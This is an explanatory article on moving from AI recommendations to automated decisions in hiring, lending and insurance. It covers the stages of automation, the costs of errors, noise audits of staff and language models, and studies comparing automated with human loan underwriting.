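# From AI recommendations to automated decisions by default in hiring, lending and insurance

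## Three ways to divide a decision between software and staff

Automated decision-making in hiring, lending and insurance means using software to decide, fully or partly, whether to accept an applicant and on what terms. Lenders have done a version of this for decades with credit scores, which turn a borrower's history into a number that predicts repayment. Employers use software to sort job applications, and insurers use it to assign applicants to risk classes and set premiums. How much the software decides varies widely. At the recommendation stage, it scores or advises, and a person decides every case. At the exception stage, it decides routine cases and sends a defined set of others to a person. At the default stage, its decision takes effect unless an audit, an appeal or an alarm prompts a person to review it.

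In an invented example, the owner of a small bakery asks a lender for £10,000 over three years to replace an oven. The lender's software uses her credit file and bank statements to estimate her chance of default at 6%. The lender's policy is to lend to anyone below 11%.

At the recommendation stage, a loan officer opens the file and sees the 6% and the word "approve". He can follow the suggestion, or override it because he knows, for example, that the bakery's street is about to be dug up for a year. The application remains undecided until he acts, even if he goes on holiday.

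Now suppose the lender has moved to the exception stage. The software approves anyone under 8%, refuses anyone over 20%, and sends an officer everyone in between, along with any file whose documents disagree. The baker gets her loan within a minute, without an officer seeing her file. If her declared income hadn't matched her bank statements, her file would have gone to an officer, who would have had full power over the decision. Officers can still change results, but only for the files they receive. Much of their old power now belongs to whoever wrote the sorting rule. A manager who raises the approval line from 8% to 10% takes a batch of decisions away from the officers without changing the model.

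At the default stage, the software decides the mismatched file too, and people get involved only afterwards. An auditor who draws the file in a monthly sample may find that the income was false, but by then the baker has already bought the oven. An alarm, triggered for example by a jump in daily approvals, may lead the lender to switch the software off, which protects it against later bad loans but doesn't reverse this one. The baker can appeal if the software refuses her, but nobody appeals against an approval, so appeals reveal only wrongful refusals. Upstart, a US lending platform, already handles most of its loans with no person involved.

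These descriptions are about who has the power to decide, and actual practice can differ from them. An officer who clicks "approve" on three hundred files an hour is at the recommendation stage on paper, but separate legal tests determine whether such a click counts as a human decision.

### Prediction, recommendation, decision, execution

The 6% is a prediction. "Approve" is a recommendation. Unlike the prediction, it depends on the lender's choice of 11% as the cutoff. The decision is the lender's commitment to lend, and execution is the contract and the transfer of money. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) distinguish these four stages in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In their credit example, a model that scores an applicant differs in law and in risk from an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) that declines the application and writes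 the refusal to the file.

People confuse executing a decision with making one, both when software executes it and when staff do. A payment system that sends £10,000 after an officer clicks a button only executes a decision. A clerk who types refusal letters from a list produced by software also only executes decisions, and the clerk's involvement doesn't turn the refusals into human decisions.

The same confusion makes statistics on automation hard to interpret. *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (the body of US state insurance regulators), reports a 2023 survey of life insurers by fourteen states. Insurers labelled each model as "automation" (no human intervention on execution), "augmentation" (the model suggests an answer to a person who decides) or "support" (the model gives information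 but suggests nothing). For automated approval and denial, they counted 29 models as automation, 11 as augmentation, 4 as support and 10 as something else. They also applied the automation label to 11 models used for approvals and denials that the survey's heading describes as not automated. They probably meant that the model runs without help while an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to insure someone and at what price, still makes the decision. If so, a count of "automated" models overstates how many decisions software makes.

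Authority and autonomy need separating for much the same reason. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a paper about supply chains, define authority as which decisions a system may make and autonomy as how independently it makes them in practice. A system can have a lot of one and very little of the other. An agent might collect the baker's statements, query an odd payment, compare her with similar businesses and write a four-page credit memo, all without help, and still have no power to lend to her. A twelve-line scorecard that adds up points has almost no autonomy, but it has complete authority over her loan if its total binds the lender.

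UK financial firms have so far given agents plenty of work and little authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results of an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents:

- 80% used agents for decision support
- 46% had agents that act within predefined rules
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions
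- 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time

No more than 9% expected to use agents for things like initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

Those figures leave out ordinary scoring models, which can be given far more authority than any agent. The previous round of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted every use of AI at 118 firms. It found that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making. Firms described 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the software makes a range of decisions and people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. This is close to the exception stage. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. One set of figures counts firms and the other counts uses, so together they don't show a trend.

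Researchers were grading the split between person and machine before any of this software existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels for remote-controlled underwater vehicles, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. In the middle of the scale, the computer acts only if the person approves; one level up, it acts unless the person vetoes in time. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale with four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) that designers could each automate to a different degree. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

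### Two kinds of error

A false approval means accepting an applicant who turns out badly, and a false rejection means turning down one who would have turned out well. The invented figures below assume that 1,000 people apply for the same kind of loan as the baker, and that 900 of them would repay and 100 would default. The lender earns £500 on each repaid loan and loses £4,000 on each default.

| | Lenient software | Strict software | Approve everyone |
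|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 880 | 820 | 900 |
| False rejections | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Defaulters rejected | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| False approvals | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Lender's profit | £120,000 | £330,000 | £50,000 |

All three policies are right about 900 people out of 1,000. The third involves no judgement, and a salesman could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. Yet the strict software earns the lender more than six times as much. Accuracy weights every error equally, but here a false approval costs eight times as much as a false rejection. The three policies would earn the same only if a default also cost £500.

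The lender's 11% cutoff comes from the same calculation. If an applicant's chance of default is *p*, the expected profit on the loan is £500 × (1 − *p*) − £4,000 × *p*, which is positive when *p* is below 500/4,500, or about 11%. For the baker, whose chance of default is 6%, the expected profit is £230. A lender with different margins would need a different cutoff even if it used the same model, which is another reason to keep the prediction separate from the recommendation.

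However, the profit row leaves out the borrowers' losses. The strict software rejects 60 more good borrowers than the lenient software. Each rejection costs the lender £500, but the baker left without an oven may lose her business. Whether to count her loss is a question of values or law that can't be settled by accuracy figures. *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the UK actuaries' professional body, makes the general point that how much error a financial firm can tolerate depends on the task.

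The table also contains information that no real lender has. The people a lender refuses never borrow from it, so it cannot directly count its false rejections.

### What counts as turning out well

Lending decisions are the easiest of the three to judge, because the borrower either repays or doesn't. Lenders commonly treat 90 days of missed payments as default. A few borrowers default within months, but lenders need a year or two to judge a batch of personal loans, and longer for mortgages. Even a repaid loan may not have been a good one for the lender, since a borrower who repays in full after six weeks pays hardly any interest.

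Hiring has no agreed outcome against which to check decisions. A manager's performance rating typically arrives after six months to a year, and it is one person's judgement, sometimes from the person who made the hire. Tenure is easy to count, but strong employees leave for better jobs and weak ones stay. Sales staff and call-centre workers produce measurable results sooner than most, so hiring software is easier to check for those jobs than for lawyers, for example.

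Insurance differs from hiring and lending because a claim is not a sign of a mistake, since insurers exist to pay claims. A false approval in insurance means covering someone at a price too low for the risk, and one car crash is almost no evidence of that. The error shows up only when claims across thousands of policies exceed the level used to set premiums. That takes about a year for car damage and several years for injuries. Life insurers would have to wait decades for deaths, so they rely on earlier evidence, such as whether a fuller medical record would have put the customer in a different risk class.

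Because the two errors differ in their consequences and in how soon anyone notices them, an organisation can sensibly be at one stage for approvals and another for rejections. A lender might let software approve small loans outright and have an officer read every proposed refusal. Employers often do the opposite, letting software screen out applicants whom no recruiter ever looks at while people make every job offer. Such an employer is at the default stage for rejections and the recommendation stage for approvals. It may tell the public in good faith that people make all its hiring decisions, although this is true only of its offers. Published figures rarely separate approvals from rejections. NAIC, for example, put automated approval and automated denial in a single category, so its counts don't show how many life insurers automate only the approvals.

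### Reasons to move on and reasons to hold back

Cost is the obvious reason to move from recommendations to automated decisions. At the recommendation stage a person still opens every file, so the lender pays for both the software and the officer. The large saving comes only when nobody opens the file. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* covers 628 firms, AI vendors and regulators, and 73% of the firms expected greater efficiency from AI by 2030, more than expected any other benefit. Measured results so far are less impressive, with 40% of respondents reporting higher profits from AI and 43% reporting no change, while 55% of firms found the value of AI hard to measure.

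Speed matters apart from cost because good applicants can go elsewhere. The baker may well take the first offer she gets, and a lender that needs four days will tend to be left with the applicants faster lenders refused. Life insurers evidently feel this pressure too. Among the pricing and underwriting tasks in the NAIC survey, shortening the time to issue a policy had the most models labelled as automation, at 32.

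A fixed scoring model is also consistent. It gives the same file the same answer every time, whereas two loan officers may give different answers. An organisation can measure how much its officers differ, and should do so before it counts consistency as a gain. A consistent system also repeats its mistakes on every similar applicant.

The main worry about removing staff from decisions is that errors will go unseen. When loan officers read every file, they catch some mistakes because a case looks odd. Without them, the lender depends on what it has arranged to record. In the 2024 UK survey, 46% of firms told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from someone else. Of 94 life insurers, 55 told the NAIC that they didn't track contracts issued with AI separately from those that went through full underwriting, though NAIC staff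 thought firms probably tracked them manually.

Liability for AI is also unsettled. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of firms, while 35% of firms preferred to decide case by case. A lender that expects its software vendor to share the blame may find that regulators hold the lender primarily responsible.

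Of the 85 life insurers that weren't using AI, 48 said they had no compelling business reason to use it, the most common explanation. Another 26 said the risk didn't suit their strategy or appetite for risk. One insurer wrote to the NAIC that canned responses lack empathy.

The last reason for caution is loss of skill, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance groups with loss of human oversight under the phrase "collective forgetting". Among traditional financial institutions, 60% worry about it, compared with 42% of their regulators. In the bakery case, loan officers learn to spot a strange application by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. An officer who sees only exceptions loses that basis for comparison, and a new recruit never acquires it. But the lender still needs people who can judge a loan when the software refers a file to them, when an applicant appeals, or when the lender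 has to switch the software off.

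## Measuring how consistent the present decisions are

Suppose a vendor tells a lender that its software wrongly approves 3% of applicants. To judge that figure, the lender needs to know how often its own loan officers make the same mistake, which takes a year or more because it has to wait for loans to go bad. But it can measure the officers' consistency within weeks by having two of them review the same files. If they reach opposite decisions on a file, at least one of them has made a mistake, however the loan turns out.

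The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such differences between decisions on identical cases "noise". Organisations rarely notice it because usually only one person reads each file.

The lender should measure noise before its officers see any software recommendations. Sibony says in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, that when a boss gives an opinion first, everyone else drifts towards it. An officer who has already read "approve" on the screen is in much the same position. If the lender installs the software first, it may never learn how its officers decided without it.

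### Running a noise audit

A noise audit gives the same cases to several people who do the same job and compares their answers. An invented lender with twenty loan officers might run one like this:

1. Draw 40 files at random from last quarter's applications. Remove the names, the original decisions and the officers' notes. (Choosing only difficult files would exaggerate the disagreement.)
2. Give all 40 files to five officers, who work alone. For each file they record a decision and an estimated chance of default.
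3. Six weeks later, give the same officers ten of the files again, mixed with new ones so that they are less likely to recognise them.
4. Compare every pair of officers on every file, and compare each officer's first and second answers.

That makes 250 judgments, or about 83 hours of work at twenty minutes each, plus the time spent on the new files.

The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* describes a similar procedure, adapted from an appendix to Kahneman's book, except that experts write fictitious cases. Invented cases avoid privacy problems, and nobody can recognise them. Real files are more useful to an organisation considering automation, because it can later run the software on them and check which of the approved borrowers repaid. The Uncertainty Project also recommends asking managers beforehand how much disagreement they expect and getting them to commit to accepting the results.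 It advises keeping individual answers anonymous, since the purpose is to assess the organisation, not to rank its staff.

When the judgments are amounts of money, the noise index for two people is the difference between their figures divided by the mean. If two underwriters quote premiums of $8,000 and $12,000, the difference is $4,000 and the mean is $10,000, so the index is 40%. If a third underwriter quotes $10,000, there are three pairs, with indices of 22%, 18% and 40%, and the mean for that file is 27%. The auditor repeats this for every file and reports the mean or median across files.

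For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is the share of pairs of officers who disagree on the same file. If four officers approve a file and one refuses it, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, or 40%. A low figure doesn't necessarily show consistency when officers approve nearly everyone. Two officers who each approved 90% of files at random would disagree on only 18% of them.

The comparisons also help show where the inconsistency comes from. Some officers may be stricter than others overall, which Kahneman and his co-authors call level noise. Pattern noise arises when officers react differently to particular cases. For example, one distrusts restaurants and another distrusts builders, though both approve the same share of applications. Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency over time, which is why files are repeated. In an excerpt from the book in Marketplace's *When noise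 influences decision making* (2021), software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two separate days, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average. A lender can reduce level noise by showing strict and lenient officers how they compare, and pattern noise by setting clearer rules about what should count.

### The insurance audit

The best-known noise audit took place in 2015 at a large insurance company. Forty-eight underwriters read realistic summaries of risks and set premiums for them, as they did in their regular work. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average premium, according to a New York Times essay excerpted by Bownds (2021). The company's executives had expected about 10%.

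Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* illustrates the result with one underwriter quoting $9,500 and another quoting $16,700. This pair's index is 55%, so it is typical, although the article presents it as more extreme than usual. If the executives had been right, the second quote would have been about $10,500.

The 2021 book *Noise* adds a second group of employees, claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. When 828 executives from various industries were asked how much variation they would expect between experts, the median answer was again 10%.

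An earlier Harvard Business Review article by Kahneman and three colleagues (2016) has different figures because its scope is different. It reports on ten kinds of decision at two financial firms, according to *Noise*, a blog post by Collins that predates the book. Average noise was 48% at one firm (range 34% to 62%) and 60% at the other (range 46% to 70%). More experienced staff did not appear to be less noisy. Kahneman gave a likely reason in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, an interview with Frueh (2022). He said underwriters never learn whether a premium was right, but grow more confident anyway because they begin to agree with their own earlier decisions.

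Noise may not be as high as 55% at every insurer or lender. The underwriters were pricing written summaries with no real money at stake, so they may have taken less care than usual. Complex insurance risks also leave far more room for judgment than a small loan with a fixed credit policy. Still, it would take a great deal of carelessness to raise noise from 10% to 55%, and Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that an investment firm's own audit found a 44% difference between its analysts' valuations of the same company. Hiring looks noisy too. According to strategy+business, the book puts the chance that two interviewers will rate the same candidate similarly at only 62% to 65%.

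The estimates of what the noise cost are much weaker evidence, because they rest on executives' guesses about the cost of a bad quote. One senior executive at the insurer put the annual cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while Kahneman spoke of billions in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*. The reasoning behind the estimates is sound, though. A quote that is too high loses the customer to a competitor, and one that is too low may not cover the claims, so the two mistakes don't cancel out.

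### Why a consistent rule can be less accurate

Noise is only one part of error. The other part is bias, meaning the average error, as when an insurer's quotes are too high overall. (Bias in this sense need not involve discrimination.) If each error is squared and the squares are averaged, the two parts add up neatly. Kahneman gives the formula in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

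mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here means the standard deviation of the judgments, which measures how widely they spread around their own average. It is different from the percentage index used in the audit. In the invented example below, the right premium for a policy is $10,000.

| | Quotes | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two underwriters | $9,000 and $13,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 5 million |
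| Rule A | always $11,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 1 million |
| Rule B | always $13,000 | $3,000 | 0 | 9 million |

The underwriters' errors are −$1,000 and +$3,000. Their squares average 5 million, which is the sum of the squared bias (1,000²) and the squared noise (2,000²). Rule A always quotes the underwriters' average, so it keeps their bias but removes their noise, and is far more accurate than they are. Rule B is as consistent as Rule A but less accurate than the underwriters. A noise audit can't show which rule is more accurate, because measuring bias requires knowing the right premium.

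The formula works for numerical judgments such as premiums. It's less useful for approvals and refusals, where one kind of mistake may cost far more than the other, as in the bakery lender's case.

An organisation may be able to reduce noise without buying a vendor's model. Averaging the quotes of four underwriters who work independently would halve the noise, although it would quadruple the work and not reduce any bias they share. Kahneman and his colleagues also propose a simple rule, which Collins describes for loans. The lender picks six to eight relevant variables, such as assets and liabilities, puts them on a common scale, and averages them into a score. Testing expensive software against a rule like this, as well as against the lender's officers, would help show whether any gain comes from the software's sophistication or just from applying a rule consistently.

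### Running the same audit on software

Kahneman told Frueh that algorithms are "noise-free", which is true of a fixed scorecard but often false of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model builds its answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, but its answers can still vary when it runs on a provider's servers, partly because the way the provider groups requests slightly changes how numbers are rounded.

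An organisation can audit a language model with the same 40 files it gave its staff. It should run each file, say, twenty times with nothing changed. Then it should change one thing at a time, such as the layout of the file, the order of candidates, the wording of the instructions or the version of the model, and measure how much more the answers vary than they did in the unchanged runs.

The audit has to compare individual decisions, because a stable average can hide many changed outcomes. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a language model that judges answers written by other models. Rerunning it with nothing changed moved the average score by only about a point but altered 21.2% of the individual outcomes. A lender could easily miss such instability if its approval rate stayed the same every week.

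Repeatability varies widely between models. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports that, on financial tasks at temperature zero, two small models produced identical output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. This measure probably overstates the problem, since two credit memos can differ in a few words and reach the same decision. Pass or fail marking is a closer analogy to approval and refusal. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked 435 geometry exams four times and gave 94.7% of candidates the same pass or fail result each time. The other 23 candidates passed in some runs and failed in others. Consistency may be lower for résumés, which don't come with marking schemes.

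When a model compares applicants side by side, the order in which they appear can affect its choice. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on résumés that differed only in their qualifications. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, its five models moved the first-listed candidate up by about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. Because the effect varies in size and direction, an employer can't correct for it with a standard adjustment and has to run each comparison in both orders or have the model score each résumé separately.

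Scoring each résumé separately doesn't remove the effect of presentation. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote invented candidates' résumés without changing the facts, for instance by adding padding, polishing the prose or scrambling the layout. With six small open-weight models, this changed how two candidates ranked against each other in roughly 29% to 46% of comparisons. Those rates are probably higher than an employer would see with a leading model, and they include even shifts from a tie to a narrow lead. With simple keyword matching, the ranking changed only 4% to 5% of the time, but the stronger candidate scored higher in fewer than half of the pairs.

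The evidence on the wording of instructions is more reassuring, though limited. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports no significant change in models' overall performance after people and a language model rephrased the prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether rewording changed racial gaps in ratings and found no detectable effect. Neither result rules out changes in individual decisions that cancel out in the average.

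A new version of a model can also change decisions without changing its measured quality. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) compares two versions of a credit model that were almost equally good at ranking applicants, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their decisions differed on 23 of 1,937 applications. Switching to a different language model can change far more decisions. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models' final judgments differed on 39% of résumés. An employer should therefore repeat the audit whenever its vendor changes the model.

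Under the old process, two applicants with identical files may get different officers, so the relevant figure for staff is how often any two officers disagree on the same file. If a single model handles every application, the comparable figure is how often two runs of it disagree. Comparing the model's reruns with one officer's repeated judgments would leave out the differences between officers, which are often the larger part of the noise. The model may well be more consistent, but if other firms use it too, an applicant it misjudges may be misjudged everywhere.

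A model's decisions can also be consistent because they don't depend on the relevant information. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when the same model had only to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that several couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. An audit should therefore include a few files that the organisation has deliberately weakened, to check that the decision changes when it should.

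One response to unstable answers is to let the software decide only when it reaches the same result on several versions of a file. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tried this on invented interview answers, each written in three styles, and withheld a recommendation unless all three versions led to the same one. In the final test of 216 answers, the rule held back 11 recommendations. Ten of those had matched the reference judgments, which Alsayed produced with the help of AI, so the rule mostly created extra work for human reviewers.

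## Automated underwriting tested against human underwriters

A noise audit can show that software is more consistent than loan officers, but not that it makes better loans. To find that out, a lender has to give loan officers and software comparable applications and wait to see which borrowers repay. Lenders rarely run such tests and publish the results. The best evidence is one comparison of mortgages and two studies of car loans, all from the United States.

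### An early comparison of mortgages

In 1995 Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from US lenders, introduced Loan Prospector, a system that rates each application "accept" or "caution". A "caution" rating means that an underwriter should look more closely. To test the system, Gates, Perry and Zorn ran it on nearly 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994 that human underwriters had already rated. They then checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. The study came out in 2002, and *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reprints its main results.

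The lender had made all of these loans, including those that people rated "caution", so the researchers could see how those turned out. The averages below combine the study's groups of loans and are scaled so that 1 is the delinquency rate of the whole sample.

| | Share rated "accept" | Delinquency of "accept" loans | Delinquency of "caution" loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.5% | 1.03 | 0.96 |
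| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.4% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

The underwriters' ratings did not predict which loans would go wrong here, since the loans they accepted went wrong slightly more often than the loans they doubted. The 1995 software accepted fewer loans than people did, but borrowers fell behind on those loans at a fifth of the average rate. The 2000 version accepted far more loans, which were riskier than those the 1995 version accepted but safer than those people accepted.

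There are reasons to discount this result. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which wanted lenders to adopt the software. All the loans came from an affordable housing initiative with one lender, whose underwriters may have deliberately relaxed their usual standards. The 2000 version may also have benefited from hindsight, because Freddie Mac built it after many loans from the same years had already succeeded or failed. Rescoring old loans also can't show what happens when software makes the decisions and sets the terms.

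### The car loan experiment

At the end of 2012, a large US car lender gave software full authority over about half of its applications, chosen at random, and left the rest to its human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports the results. About two million applications produced about 140,000 loans. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the two sets of loans should come from the underwriting, not the applicants.

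The borrowers were risky, so they paid high interest rates. The average loan was about $17,800 over nearly six years at about 19% interest, and almost a quarter of borrowers defaulted.

Loans underwritten by people earned the lender a profit of 26.4% on the money it put in. Loans underwritten by the software earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. Their default rate was also 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%. The profit figures leave out the underwriters' pay, so the lender's total gain from automation was presumably larger.

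Many loans were still running when the data ended in 2019, so the researchers had to estimate their remaining payments, but the result doesn't depend on those estimates. In 2021 slides, Jansen and colleagues report a gap of 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans old enough to have run their full term.

An early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports no difference in defaults 12 or 18 months after the loans began. By 24 months the software's loans were defaulting 6.9% less often than the human underwriters' loans, and by 36 months 8.3% less often. A lender that ended its trial after a year would have seen no difference.

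The software used a simple equation that combined risk factors such as income and credit score, which the lender had estimated from past loans, according to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues. That fits the earlier suggestion that much of the gain from automation may come from applying a reasonable rule consistently. The software's interest rates were slightly closer than the human underwriters' rates to what a loan's recorded details would predict.

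### What the underwriters could change

When someone buys a car on credit, the dealer typically sends the application to several lenders, and they bid for the loan. This lender competed with three to ten others for each loan. Its underwriters decided whether to approve the application, and they also chose the interest rate and the discount (how much less than face value the lender would pay the dealer). Human underwriters used written guidelines to place each borrower in a risk tier with its own price, and dealers sometimes told them things that weren't in the application.

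The software charged 0.44 percentage points more interest on average than the human underwriters did. That costs the borrower about $300 over the full term of a typical loan, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers. The human underwriters may have bid low to win more loans, but the two sides ended up with about the same number.

The human underwriters had a financial incentive to complete loans. According to Indarte's (2021) conference discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. They therefore earned something immediately from every loan, good or bad, while the software earned no commission.

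One of the lender's rules shows how this could distort decisions. If a high-risk borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Human underwriters made an unusually large number of loans just below 125%, and those borrowers got lower rates than others near the limit despite being riskier. The software's lead in profit was 7.5 points just below the limit, compared with 2.3 points for loans a little further from it. Its advantage in three-year defaults was also 8 points larger just below the limit.

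Exploiting this rule can't explain the whole gap, since the software also did better on loans the rule didn't affect. But underwriters who wanted to win auctions could have bid too low on any loan.

### Where the gap arose

The software's lead in profit was largest among the riskiest borrowers. The table gives that lead in percentage points for borrowers grouped by credit score and by debt relative to income.

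| | Low credit score | Medium credit score | High credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| Medium debt | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| Low debt | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

Jansen and colleagues conclude that people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, and that people did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. The first conclusion is less clear than the second, because even among borrowers with high credit scores and little debt, the software led by 2.64 points, close to its average lead.

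In this study, a loan is complex if its outcome is hard to predict from its recorded details. To measure complexity, the researchers trained models on loans made before the experiment and identified which kinds of loan produced the largest prediction errors. Complexity is closely tied to risk. If a model correctly gives a borrower a chance of default *p*, its average error is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 11 percentage points when *p* is 6% and 48 when *p* is 40%. The researchers therefore compared loans with the same predicted risk, and the software's lead still grew with complexity. After they accounted for complexity, higher risk made little difference to that lead.

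This raises a doubt about the usual exception stage, in which people get the hard cases. If the car lender's results applied to the bakery's lender, whose officers review every applicant with a chance of default between 8% and 20%, those officers would be deciding the applications on which they lose the most money compared with the software.

The experiment compared people working without the software with the software working alone, so it didn't test an arrangement in which officers handle only exceptions. Those officers might see the software's score and have more time for each file. Some evidence suggests that this kind of combination helps. In a randomised experiment with 428 lenders, Costello, Down and Mehta found that human discretion slightly improved on a machine's recommendations.

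### Doubts about the experiment

Indarte praised the study but questioned whether it shows that people are worse at judging complex loans. Complex loans may be easier to manipulate, so the underwriters' poor results on them could reflect their incentives rather than their judgment. Indarte suggested checking whether underwriters exploited the 125% limit more often on complex loans, and whether they beat the software at maximising their own pay. If incentives are the cause, a lender might recover some of the lost profit by changing how it pays its staff, without buying any software.

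The random assignment is also open to doubt, because the researchers had no detailed data on rejected applicants and couldn't confirm that people and software started with similar applications. Only about 7% of applications became loans, and each side selected and priced its own. The experiment therefore compares two complete ways of running the business, which is what a lender wants to know. It doesn't establish that the software was better at predicting whether a particular person would default, and it can't show how many good borrowers either side turned away.

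Indarte also doubted that the result would carry over to loans that depend on information outside the file, such as loans to small businesses. For example, a local loan officer may know about roadworks affecting a bakery. Car loans are also unusual because people who need a car to get to work will try hard to keep paying, so a lender may be able to charge them more without causing many extra defaults. If every lender adopted similar software, competition might eliminate the extra profit.

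### Car loans in the pandemic

The experiment's data end before the pandemic. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) finds that automated underwriting got worse relative to human underwriting when the economy suddenly changed.

The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed. For a hypothetical example, suppose the default rate rises from 2% to 3% on automated loans and falls from 2% to 1.5% on loans underwritten by people. The estimated effect is the 1-point rise plus the half-point fall, or 1.5 points. Constant differences between the groups don't affect the estimate, but the method depends on the assumption that both would have followed the same trend without the pandemic. Khoei found no sign that they were diverging beforehand.

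A further difficulty is that lenders don't choose at random which loans to automate, but usually let software approve the straightforward ones. Khoei got around this by studying the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, which automated far more loans once a borrower's credit score passed certain cutoffs. At Nissan, the automated share jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers who score 719 and 721 are nearly identical, so if their default rates differ, the difference in underwriting is a plausible cause. The sample contained about 180,000 new-car loans to borrowers near the cutoffs.

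Khoei found no significant difference between automated and human underwriting before the pandemic, but the estimate is so imprecise that even a gap of ten percentage points could have gone undetected. After the pandemic began, the default rate on automated loans rose relative to that on human-underwritten loans, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months.

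The last figure, 14.3 points, is too large to take literally, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 26 points. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months, and the rate was lower still for loans made after the pandemic began. Software approved about a third of the loans. If every automated loan had become 14.3 points more likely to default, that alone would have raised the default rate for the later loans to nearly 5%. At most, the estimate could apply to the small group of borrowers whose treatment depended on the cutoff. After Khoei's statistical adjustments, crossing a cutoff changed the underwriting of only about one borrower in twelve. The method therefore estimates the effect of automation by multiplying a small difference in defaults by more than ten, which also multiplies any error in that difference.

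A broader comparison, covering 4.5 million loans, gives more believable numbers. The share of loans defaulting within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both people and software. But the two groups of lenders had different customers. Before the pandemic, the default rate was 8.3% at the mixed lenders and 2.2% at the automated ones. Government support during the pandemic may have helped the mixed lenders' customers more, regardless of how their loans were approved. Khoei compared borrowers with similar incomes and credit scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

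Khoei's explanation is that human underwriters saw what was happening and became more cautious. They could anticipate layoffs in particular industries, and they knew that credit scores were misleadingly high because relief programmes were keeping people from falling behind. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is shaky. The July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* used 13,924 loans, estimated an effect of 6.3 points, and found that lenders hadn't generally changed their loan terms. The September version, with its larger sample, reports that automated loans became larger relative to the value of the car, by an estimated 57 percentage points, which is as hard to believe as the 14.3.

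Higher interest rates on the automated loans don't explain much either. In *Essays in Consumer Credit Markets* (2026), Khoei's dissertation, an extra percentage point of interest raises the default rate by 0.41 points. The September version estimates that rates on automated loans rose by 3.3 points relative to the others, so the higher rates would account for only about 1.4 of the 14.3 points.

The study is reasonable evidence that automated underwriting did worse than human underwriting for a while, but poor evidence of how much worse. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with data from the pandemic.

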